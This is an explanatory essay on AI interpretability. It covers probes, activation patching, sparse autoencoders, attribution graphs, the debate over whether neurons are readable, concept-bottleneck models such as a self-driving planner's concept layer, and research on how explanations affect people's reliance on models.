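To understand how a network produces an output, people need to know what quantities it calculates, how these affect one another, and how changing one would change the output. An engineer who understood Zednik's imagined credit network could identify the internal values that represent its category "foolhardy", list which entries raise them, and predict that halving them would lower the applicant's risk from 0.794 to, for example, 0.6. She could then halve them and check. Feature attributions and counterfactuals make no predictions about the inside of the network, so she couldn't test them this way.

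Mechanistic interpretability research looks for explanations of this kind. The announcement of *Towards Monosemanticity*, a paper on the inside of a small language model, notes that researchers can record every neuron (another word for a unit), silence or stimulate it, and test how the network responds to any input. The hard part is working out what the recorded values, called activations, mean.

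### Reading and changing internal values

A probe is a small model trained to predict a fact from a network's activations. Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model encodes which state a city is in. They run the model on 500 sentences about cities in Texas and 500 about cities in other American states, and record the activations at one layer just after each city's name. Then they train a probe, in this case a weighted sum of those activations, to give a high value for cities in Texas and a low one for the rest, and test it on new cities. If it gets 95% of these right, the layer contains information about the state.

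A model may not use the information that a probe finds in its activations. A probe might recover an applicant's place of birth from a credit network's activations because it correlates with her postcode and first language, even if the later layers don't use it. A complicated probe might also work out the answer itself, for instance by learning to guess which state a city is in from the spelling of the city's name. Researchers therefore usually keep probes simple.

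To find out whether the model uses a value, researchers have to change it. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and the same sentence with Oakland, which is in California. They save the activations from the Dallas run, start the Oakland run again, and overwrite the activations at one layer and one word with the saved ones. Suppose the model's score for "Austin" minus its score for "Sacramento" is 4 in the Dallas run and −4 in the Oakland run, and the patch raises the second figure to 2. The patch has then restored

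(2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 75%

of the difference. By repeating this for every layer and word, researchers can map where the difference between the two cities affects the answer. It is the same test that an engineer could run on the adding program by copying in a carry from another sum.

Changing a value is better evidence than reading it, because two values can rise and fall together without either affecting the other. When a model processes "Dallas", one group of neurons might respond to Texas and another to American football. Both would be active just before the model answers "Austin", and a probe could detect either. If overwriting the Texas neurons changes the answer and overwriting the football neurons doesn't, the answer depended on the Texas neurons.

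Interventions can mislead too. If two groups of neurons both carry the state, silencing one may change nothing, just as a bank with two sufficient reasons to refuse an applicant would still refuse if one were removed. Patching a whole layer copies everything that differs between the Dallas and Oakland prompts, so it shows that something in that layer matters, but not that it is the state. To show that, researchers need to divide the activations into meaningful parts.

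### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret individually. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls this polysemanticity. It proposes that a network can store more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern of activations across several neurons. The patterns overlap, but this does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

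Two neurons can hold three features this way. For example, the pattern for Texas could be (1, 0), for California (−0.5, 0.87) and for Georgia (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows, these patterns point 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching number in that feature's pattern, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero. For a prompt about Texas, the total is 1 for Texas and −0.5 for each of the other two states, which becomes zero. A prompt about both Texas and California produces activations of (0.5, 0.87), and the layer then gets only 0.5 for each of those two states. Someone who watched only the first neuron would see it respond to all three states and might conclude that it has no clear meaning.

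A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this packing. It is a second network that takes the activations h from one place in the model and performs two steps:

f = max(0, W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Here f is a list of features, usually several times longer than h, and ĥ is an attempt to rebuild h from that list. Training adjusts the W's and b's to minimize

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the values in f)

so that the autoencoder rebuilds the activations accurately while using few features at a time. In the example, an ideal autoencoder would turn (−0.5, 0.87) into (0, 1, 0), which means California and nothing else. People or a language model then read the passages in which each feature is most active and give it a name.

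*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. An evaluator who didn't know which were features and which were neurons rated the features much easier to interpret.

But the features depend on the autoencoder as well as the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same part of an open language model, changing only the random starting values. The autoencoders shared just 30% of their features. Autoencoders can also find features that look meaningful in a network with random parameters, much as some saliency maps outlined a bird for a network that had learned nothing. According to the essay *Methodological disaster zone*, autoencoders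 also do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts inside models. A feature's name is therefore a hypothesis that researchers still have to test by changing the feature.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues examined a model's computation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly continued with "Austin". The model could have reached this answer in two ways. It might have learned in training that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin". Or it might have recalled first that Dallas is in Texas, and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Either way, the answer is the same, and a feature attribution could highlight "Dallas" and "capital".

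To find out which happened, the researchers built an attribution graph, a diagram of how features affected one another on a single prompt. They first trained a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder predicts the output of a layer of neurons from its input, so it can replace those neurons. Replacing all the model's neurons this way produces a "replacement model" made of features that people can try to name.

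The researchers then adapted the replacement model to this prompt. They fixed how strongly each word draws on each earlier word at the values from the original run, and added a correction wherever the replacement's activations differed from the original's. With these held constant, the input to each feature is the sum of contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt and the corrections. If a Dallas feature has a strength of 3 and its connection to a Texas feature is 0.5, it adds 1.5 to the Texas feature's input. Finally, the researchers removed the weak connections and manually grouped features with similar meanings.

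In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that make the model more likely to name a capital. The Texas features and the capital features both feed into features that raise the score of "Austin". The graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to "Austin".

These findings came from a stand-in, so the researchers tested them on the original model. They found the features that represented California in a similar prompt about Oakland. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they turned the Texas features off and the California features on, and the model answered "Sacramento". With Georgia features instead, it answered "Atlanta".

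The word "Dallas" stayed in the prompt throughout the experiment. If the model had relied only on a memorized link between Dallas and Austin, changing its internal representation of the state would not have changed the answer. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the model worked out the state and used it. The direct link may also have contributed, so "it recalled Texas, then Austin" accurately describes an important part of the process, but perhaps not all of it.

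### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas case and the sum 36 + 59 come from that quarter, and nobody knows whether the other prompts involve the same kinds of computation. Anthropic also says understanding a graph takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

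The replacement model is a rough copy. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on the method, reports tests of one built for a smaller model with 18 layers. The uncorrected replacement predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the prompts. Adding corrections makes the two agree exactly, but nobody has interpreted the numbers that make up those corrections, so the more they contribute to an answer, the less of it is explained. The graph also can't show why the model drew on "Dallas" when it was about to answer, because the researchers fixed that in advance.

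Even a complete record of a network may not settle which explanation of it is right. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to let them list every candidate explanation. The networks computed logical functions such as "exactly one of a and b is true". One way to compute this is to check that at least one is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check separately for a without b and b without a, and accept either.

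Méloux and colleagues tried two common strategies. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own, and then interpret it. The second is to start from an algorithm and search for internal values that behave as the algorithm predicts when researchers change them. Neither strategy produced a single explanation. With the first, several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit fitted more than one interpretation. With the second, several algorithms passed the intervention tests, and one algorithm matched different parts of the same network. The tests that distinguish the adding program with a table from the one that carries digits are evidently not always strict enough to rule out all but one explanation.

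If a network contains two circuits that can each perform a task, a researcher who finds one has found something real, and is wrong only if they call it the only mechanism. Incompatible algorithms that fit the same network are a more serious problem. Logical functions of two inputs are an extreme case, since there are only four input combinations to test, while the Dallas experiment could draw on many cities and states. But a large network also has far more parts from which someone could assemble a rival explanation.

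Méloux and colleagues suggest that people may not need a unique explanation if the one they have predicts what the network will do and shows how to change it. That would satisfy an engineer repairing a fault, but it is less satisfactory for an applicant who was refused, because two explanations that pass the same tests could still point to different reasons for the refusal.

### Putting activations into words

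Naming features takes time, so some researchers train a second model to describe activations in ordinary language. Neuronpedia (2026), an open platform for exploring the inside of models, offers one such tool, the natural language autoencoder. An ordinary autoencoder reduces activations to a list of features and rebuilds them from the list. In a natural language autoencoder, one model writes a passage of text from the activations instead, and another tries to rebuild the activations from that passage.

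For the Dallas prompt, the text might be "The model has Texas in mind and is about to name its capital." This is much easier to read than a graph, but it needs the same checks as any other explanation. A model that has learned from human writing could mention Texas simply because people associate Texas with Dallas. Accurate rebuilding makes this less likely, because a guess would usually lose details. But it shows only that the text carries information about the activations. The two models might still use a phrase in a way no human reader would expect.

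Researchers can test the description the same way they test a graph. They can swap in activations from the Oakland prompt and see whether "Texas" becomes "California" in the description. They can also change whatever the description identifies as the state and see whether the model's answer changes too.

A description of a neuron can be accurate but omit the neuron's effect on the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in an open Llama model that makes the model more likely to write "John". It does this both when a prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. An existing automated description, based on the inputs that activate the neuron, doesn't mention John, so someone relying on it could not have predicted the effect of switching the neuron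 off.

### The dispute over readable neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Cammarata argued that most neurons are readable. If he is right, researchers have less need for sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, had earlier helped establish the opposite view.

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in an early image classifier called InceptionV1, responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it responds to V shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it is also active for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that they share the V shape.

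Cammarata also withdraws the example that introduced many researchers to superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. He and a colleague had assumed that later neurons would recombine the dog neurons to recover the car feature. He now says that no neuron does this, and that he knows of no other published example.

Cammarata's other evidence from image models comes from retraining InceptionV1 with architectural changes that help deep layers learn, while keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the retrained model. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the small ones used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, instead of mixing more unrelated things. If networks mix unrelated things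 because they run out of neurons, the small versions should have mixed more of them.

For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative values separately and calls each a pole. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. When a neuron seems to have unrelated jobs, he usually finds that one developed from another during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

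These percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many of a neuron's weak activations the auditor includes, as Cammarata says. In 2023, a project he led at OpenAI judged 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. The Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. Better tools probably explain some of the increase, but he has also changed what he measures. Comparing 1.7% with 90% is even less like-for-like, as thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*.

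Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Someone who already knows that a neuron responds to cats and cars can nearly always think of something the two have in common. But people may also call a neuron polysemantic because they lack the right concept. A comment on the post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a detector that reacts both when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix. These responses would seem unrelated to anyone who had never heard of entropy. The way to decide whether a neuron has a single meaning is to settle on a description first and then test how well it predicts the neuron's responses to new cases.

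In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), AI agents studied neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test. If a neuron activates on passages about Colorado, even the vague description "American places" would separate most of those passages from random text.

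In a harder test, the other model simulated a neuron's activations token by token. The researchers silenced the neuron and substituted the simulated values. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage from silencing that they considered recoverable. This is much better evidence than the 90% figure because it depends on an intervention in the model rather than on a judgment about what counts as one meaning. The descriptions work less well for weak activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

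Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons contribute to the output rather than what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The neuron for "John" is active in unrelated contexts but adds the same word in each. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they also used neurons to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

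Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, people might not understand the network, because correct labels alone would not show how the neurons work together. Nanda gives the deliberately absurd example of a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), though there is no agreed way to calculate such a percentage.

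There are also many neurons to follow. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off all but the strongest 7.8% of activations in the model's specialised groups of neurons raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), allowed the same increase in error in 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number of neurons needed still rose, from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. At one description per second, a person would need more than three days to read about the neurons that the largest model needs for a single token.

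Explaining a single answer may involve far fewer neurons, since this count includes every neuron the model needs to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. Cammarata also expects AI agents to do much of the explaining, with each explanation narrowing down what neighbouring neurons could mean. People would then rely on explanations written by language models, and would need to test them by intervention, as Tigges and colleagues did.

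## Models whose explanation is part of the mechanism

Researchers who describe the neurons of a finished network have to check whether their descriptions match what the network does. Developers can avoid some of this work by building a model that computes with quantities people already understand. Researchers call such a model inherently interpretable, and the bank's three-term rule is an example. Models that take in camera images or text are much harder to build this way.

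### Rule lists and additive models

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a computer applies in order until one fits. A bank's list might be:

- If the applicant has paid late three times or more, refuse.
- Otherwise, if the debt ratio is above 60%, refuse.
- Otherwise, if income is above €30,000, approve.
- Otherwise, refuse.

An algorithm can choose these conditions and cutoffs from records of past borrowers. For an applicant with an income of €40,000, a debt ratio of 35% and two late payments, the third rule applies and the bank approves her application. She can follow every step, but a list of 300 rules would be too long for her to follow.

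An additive model extends the weighted sum by giving each input a curve instead of a single multiplier:

score = f₁(income) + f₂(debt ratio) + f₃(late payments)

Training determines the shape of each curve. The first late payment might lower the score by 5 points, the second by 25 and any further ones by nothing, a pattern no single multiplier can express. Since the contributions add up, three graphs show the entire model. Developers can also include terms for pairs of inputs. For the formula 2a + b + 2ab, for example, a table with four entries shows the combined effect of a job and savings. The income graph also shows whether the curve rises or falls at the applicant's own income, which a score of +10 for income does not show.

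The best-known example of what such a model can reveal dates from the 1990s, when researchers trained several kinds of model on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a method that learned rules from the same records produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment had lowered their death rate. A hospital that sent them home because of the prediction would have withheld that treatment.

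Caruana and colleagues recount this history in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The researchers decided against using the neural network on patients, partly because it might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model with pair terms on pneumonia records. It also learned the asthma pattern, but as a visible term that a doctor could remove. The model was about as accurate as the opaque models they compared it with.

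The asthma term showed the pattern the model had learned, but not why it existed. Doctors had to recognise it as strange and supply the fact about intensive care, so they could have missed a pattern that looked medically sensible. The pattern was also true of the data, since patients with asthma did die less often under the care they received. As with the health programme that used predicted cost as a measure of need, the model accurately predicted something other than what the decision required.

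Removing the asthma term after training is safer than deleting the asthma column beforehand. Without the column, the model could learn the same pattern from a feature correlated with asthma, such as an inhaler prescription.

### Concept bottlenecks

Additive models need inputs that mean something on their own, and a curve for the brightness of one pixel would tell a reader nothing. Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, use a network to turn such inputs into named concepts and then compute the output from the concepts alone. Madsen and colleagues write this as

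x → c → y

where x is the input, c is a list of concept values and y is the output.

In Zednik's imagined credit network, the category "foolhardy" emerged in training, and an engineer would have to find it. To build a bottleneck, the bank would instead choose its concepts in advance and label past applicants with them. Training would then reduce two errors together: the difference between the concept values and the labels, and the difference between the predicted risk and what each borrower did. Suppose the last stage is

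risk = 0.1 + 0.5 × foolhardy + 0.3 × unstable income

An applicant with values of 0.8 and 0.2 has a risk of 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.56. If an employee finds that the first value is wrong and sets it to 0, the risk falls to 0.16. The employee can predict this without a probe or activation patching, because only these three terms can affect the output.

The network that calculates the concept values is still opaque. The employee can see that 0.8 raised the risk, but not how the network arrived at 0.8.

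### The Concept-Wrapper Network

Researchers from MIT and the self-driving car company Motional put a concept layer into a real car. They described their Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, in *Nature* in September 2026. It works inside the planner, the part of the software that decides where the car should go. According to MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, a planner turns data from cameras and laser sensors into a summary of the surroundings and uses it to choose a trajectory.

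CW-Net sits in the middle of an existing planner and converts its internal summary into values for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The planner's last stage then has to use those values to score the possible trajectories. People in the car can see the values in real time. The researchers trained the concept layer on 130 million examples of driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts.

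The researchers also designed CW-Net to imitate the decisions of existing planners, so that adding it would not make the car drive worse. Tomov (2026) reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that its driving performance differs from that of leading planners by less than 1%. Tomov works for Motional and helped to lead the research, so this is the developers' own assessment. The explanations apply only to the planner with the concept layer in it, since the original planner may have chosen the same trajectory for other reasons.

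In one test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the cause. But the display showed a high value for a stopped vehicle, although none was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped.

Removing the cone refuted the driver's explanation, but it didn't prove that the phantom vehicle was the cause. The main evidence for that is the planner's design, because its last stage could act only on the concepts. Tomov attributes the phantom vehicle to the planner's training data. The concept display can't show whether this is correct, because the mistake arose in the opaque layers before it.

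Centrum.cz's *Autonomní auto podivně zabrzdilo u kuželu*, a Czech press report, describes another case in which the car kept stopping near a passenger pick-up area. The display showed a raised value for "close to another vehicle", which suggested changing the car's position relative to some parked cars. When the driver did so, the value fell and the car drove on.

In the most serious case, the car stopped whenever it approached a cyclist, so the safety driver believed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. But the value for "close to cyclist" was low, so the driver became more cautious. Later analysis showed that the planner had chosen a trajectory that would have caused a collision, and that a separate emergency system had braked.

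Accounts differ on what went wrong. MIT AeroAstro attributes the failure to a model that could not properly detect the cyclist. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports, more precisely, that the car's perception system detected the cyclist but the experimental planner was not set up to use that information.

CW-Net can be faithful to the planner's decision without explaining what the whole car did. In the cyclist case, the braking came from outside the planner, which contradicts Tomov's claim that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. The mismatch between the explanation and the car's behaviour was useful here, since it alerted the driver to a fault that the car's safe behaviour had hidden.

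The researchers also tested whether the concepts helped people predict the car's behaviour. One online study had 9 experts from Motional and 30 nonexperts. Another, with 99 people after exclusions for failed attention checks, compared the concepts with information about speed and steering. According to The Rundown, the concepts improved predictions, including during surprising events in the larger study. Centrum.cz reports that people benefited most when the car's behaviour contradicted their first guess.

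Comparing the concepts with speed and steering is a good test, because any extra information might help people somewhat. But a person was driving the car in the larger study's public-road recordings, so participants did not see the planner handle traffic. Both studies measure simulatability, so they support the claim that the concepts help people anticipate behaviour. The claim that the concepts describe the planner's process rests on the planner's design. Nobody has yet shown that CW-Net prevents crashes. Its developers call it a proof of concept, tested in limited scenarios on one type of planner, and say that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display.

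### Concept leakage and wrong values

Even when a decision must pass through a named concept, the concept's value can carry information that its name does not mention. This is called concept leakage. For example, a value called "sports" might also carry information about gender. Madsen and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is causally faithful if changing a concept's value has the effect that the explanation predicts. It is semantically faithful if the concept's name accurately describes what the value represents.

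The credit model could leak in the same way. Suppose applicants born abroad defaulted more often in the bank's records. Training rewards accurate predictions of default as well as accurate concepts, so the network may learn to give applicants with steady jobs an "unstable income" value of 0 if they were born locally and 0.2 if they were born abroad. Both values round to "stable", so comparing them with the labels would reveal no errors. But because the concept has a weight of 0.3, the extra 0.2 adds 0.06 to the predicted risk of those born abroad.

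The bank could then tell an applicant that "unstable income" added 0.06 to her risk. The statement would be causally faithful, because setting that value to 0 would remove 0.06 from her risk. She would conclude that the bank had doubts about her job, when it had penalized her for her place of birth.

Rounding every concept value to 0 or 1 would stop this particular leak, but the model could no longer distinguish a slightly unstable income from a very unstable one. An auditor could instead look for the leak by comparing the values of applicants who have the same employment history but different birthplaces, since reading one applicant's explanation would not be enough to find it.

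Because of leakage, a low value for "close to cyclist" doesn't prove that the last stage had no information about the cyclist. Another concept, such as "close to another vehicle", could have carried that information, so the later analysis of the planned trajectory was necessary.

A concept value can also be wrong about the world, as with the phantom vehicle. The Rundown reports that CW-Net's validation results include errors in recognising concepts, and Centrum.cz reports that the bicycle concept performed worse than others. If the planner acts on a mistaken value, a faithful explanation has to include the mistake. That helps an engineer look for the fault, but a passenger who reads "approaching stopped vehicle" may believe there is a stopped vehicle ahead.

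### Readable language models

A few dozen concepts may be enough for a planner, but not for a model that writes about any subject. In 2019 Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use readable models for important decisions rather than explain opaque ones. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, replies that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. Researchers have instead tried to make parts of language models readable.

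Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, built Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, around their vocabulary of 33,000 concepts. Just before the last step, a concept module divides the score of each possible token into a sum:

ℓ(y) = φ₁(y) + φ₂(y) + … + φₙ(y) + ρ(y)

Here ℓ(y) is the score of token y, each φ is the contribution of one concept, and the residual ρ(y) is the part that no named concept accounts for. Suppose the score for "refuse" is 4.0, with 2.1 from "debt", 0.9 from "missed payments", 0.4 from other concepts and a residual of 0.6. Removing "debt" at this step would lower the score to exactly 1.9. The concepts do not interact in this sum, so the methods that gave different results for the job and savings would give the same result here.

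The residual is needed because even 33,000 concepts don't cover everything a text may depend on. If the residual made up 3.6 of the 4.0 points, the sum would still be exact but would explain very little. Madsen and colleagues therefore require that the named concepts account for a minimum share of the prediction and that the rest be reported.

Madsen and colleagues also trained Steerling-8B to fill in hidden tokens, which gives it a natural baseline for input attributions. To measure the effect of a word, they hide it and see how the score changes. The model saw many texts with hidden words during training, so this test avoids the unrealistic inputs that SHAP can create. Steerling-8B can also retrieve training texts that resemble its output, but they do not claim that those texts caused it.

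Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. This comparison can't isolate how much readability reduces performance, because Steerling-8B also had less training. Better evidence comes from Madsen and colleagues, who trained two types of model with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They report that the module causes only a small, fixed shift in the exponents that describe how models scale, and conclude that the performance lost to interpretability does not grow as models scale.

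That conclusion may be slightly too strong, because a fixed shift in an exponent isn't necessarily a fixed overhead. If one quantity grows as C^0.50 and another as C^0.49, where C is computing power, their ratio changes by about 7% with every thousandfold increase in C. More surprisingly, in larger models more of each prediction went through named concepts and less through the residual. These are the company's own measurements, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model. The layers that determine how active "debt" is are still opaque.

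In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make more of the computation readable without choosing concepts in advance. They trained small language models with almost all connections set to zero, so that each unit affected only a few others. Then they looked for the smallest circuit that could still perform a given task.

One task was to close quoted text in code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. A later step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. Across the tasks, such circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar prediction error.

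Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of equal ability, a much larger increase than for Steerling-8B. People also have to work out what each unit means after training, though a small circuit makes their interpretation easier to test. A concept module adds little computation partly because it makes only the end of the process readable, whereas the sparse circuits can be followed from input to output.

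Leonelli proposes using a language model to handle the text and a readable model, a Bayesian network, to do the reasoning. A Bayesian network is a diagram of how facts depend on one another, with explicit probabilities attached. For an application for state benefits, the language model would read the documents and suggest values for facts such as employment, income and residency. The Bayesian network would calculate eligibility from those values, and a language model would put the result into words. If the suggested values were inconsistent, the network would send back a question.

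An applicant could then challenge a specific fact or dependency in the diagram. But the proposal is untested, and Leonelli considers the translation from text into facts its most uncertain part. If the language model misread an income of €1,800 as €2,800, and nothing else in the file conflicted with it, the network would compute correctly from a wrong number. The applicant could still spot the error if her explanation included the figure itself.

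### The Rashomon effect

Developers often have many equally accurate models to choose from. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If L(f) is the error of model f and f* is the best model of a given type, the Rashomon set contains every model of that type with

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

where ε is a difference small enough to ignore.

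If a task has a large Rashomon set, the set may well include a model that people can read, so a bank should look for one before using an opaque network. The additive pneumonia model shows that such a search can succeed, though success is less likely for photographs or text, where no short rule comes close to a network's accuracy. A large set also lets the bank choose an equally accurate model that doesn't penalize people born abroad.

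But the Rashomon effect also means that a readable model's reasons may depend on an arbitrary choice. Suppose the bank has two rules, each right about 900 of 1,000 past borrowers. Under one, it refuses anyone with at least two late payments, and under the other, anyone with a debt ratio above 40%. An applicant with two late payments and a debt ratio of 45% would fail both, but the reason the bank gave her would depend on which rule it used. If her debt ratio were 35%, she would fail only the late-payment rule.

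Madsen and colleagues respond to this problem by using the same concepts, baseline and method of dividing the score in every training run. This makes explanations from different runs easier to compare, but they can still disagree.

Under either of the bank's rules, the applicant receives a faithful explanation of why that rule refused her, but not of why the bank chose it over an equally accurate rule that might have approved her. To answer that, the bank would have to run her application through the alternatives and tell her how many would have given her the loan.

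## What explanations do for the people who read them

A loan officer who reads an explanation next to a model's output may feel that she understands the model, get better at predicting its outputs, make better decisions with its help, or learn to rely on it only when it is right. Experiments show that people can experience one of these effects without the others.

### More trust without better decisions

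Overreliance means accepting a wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measures overreliance as the share of a system's wrong outputs that people accept.

Suppose the loan officer decides 100 applications with a model that is right in 50 cases and wrong in 50, first without explanations and then with them. These counts are invented:

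| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs she follows (of 50) | 35 | 40 |
| Wrong outputs she follows (of 50) | 25 | 30 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 60 | 60 |

The explanations increase her trust equally in right and wrong outputs, so she gains five correct decisions and loses five.

If the model were right in 80 of 100 cases and she followed it at the same rates, her correct decisions would rise from 66 to 72, but she would be no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. She could have got 80 right by following the model every time. A researcher might still credit the explanations with helping her decide.

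*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) identified eight earlier studies that seemed to show a benefit from explanations, but in which the model alone did better than people using it with explanations. In one, doctors predicted which patients' blood oxygen would fall dangerously low. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the doctors scored 0.66 alone and 0.78 with the model and its explanations, while the model alone scored 0.81.

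Relying on a system at the right times doesn't guarantee good decisions. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two people who classify images with a system that is right only 10% of the time. Both can always tell when it is right, so they accept its answer then and otherwise answer for themselves. If one is 80% accurate alone and the other 50%, their accuracy with the system is 82% and 55%.

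It is also unfair to expect people to rely on a system only when it is right if nobody can know the outcome in advance. Two borrowers with identical files may receive the same favourable prediction, and one may repay while the other defaults. Fok and Weld would instead judge reliance by whether the loan officer could expect the system to do better than she would.

### Being able to predict a model

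*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested several of these effects together. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Most had help from a model that computed a weighted sum, like the bank's rule. Some of them saw the model's multipliers and others saw only its predictions, and the model used either two inputs or eight. For the typical apartments, every version made the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

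For each apartment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the multipliers of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions. Their reported confidence in the model was also slightly higher, by 0.25 on a five-point scale, than that of people who saw the eight-input model as a black box. But they didn't follow the model's predictions any more closely, even though on typical apartments people would have done better on average by copying the model.

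The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the model's multipliers, including the one for bathrooms, corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The result held in a second experiment with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, but the difference in confidence did not.

The later experiments suggest that the extra detail distracted people from the odd apartment. When people estimated every price before seeing the model, those shown the multipliers corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When an on-screen note pointed out the unusual apartments, the disadvantage of seeing the multipliers essentially disappeared. A readable model therefore doesn't have to make people less alert, but its display may need to point out the cases where it could fail.

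People who can predict a system's outputs may still miss its errors. The self-driving studies measured prediction, so they do not show whether people would intervene at the right moments.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People's sense of being helped by an explanation is a poor guide to whether it improved their accuracy. Bansal and colleagues had people answer logic questions from the US law school admission test with a model's recommendations. Among people who saw only the model's answer and its confidence, 45% said the AI's assistance helped them. This rose to 63% among those who also saw written arguments, including one for a second answer when the model was unsure. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

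Psychologists have a partial explanation for this gap. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write down step by step how one worked. People then rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was weaker for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for procedures, such as recipes.

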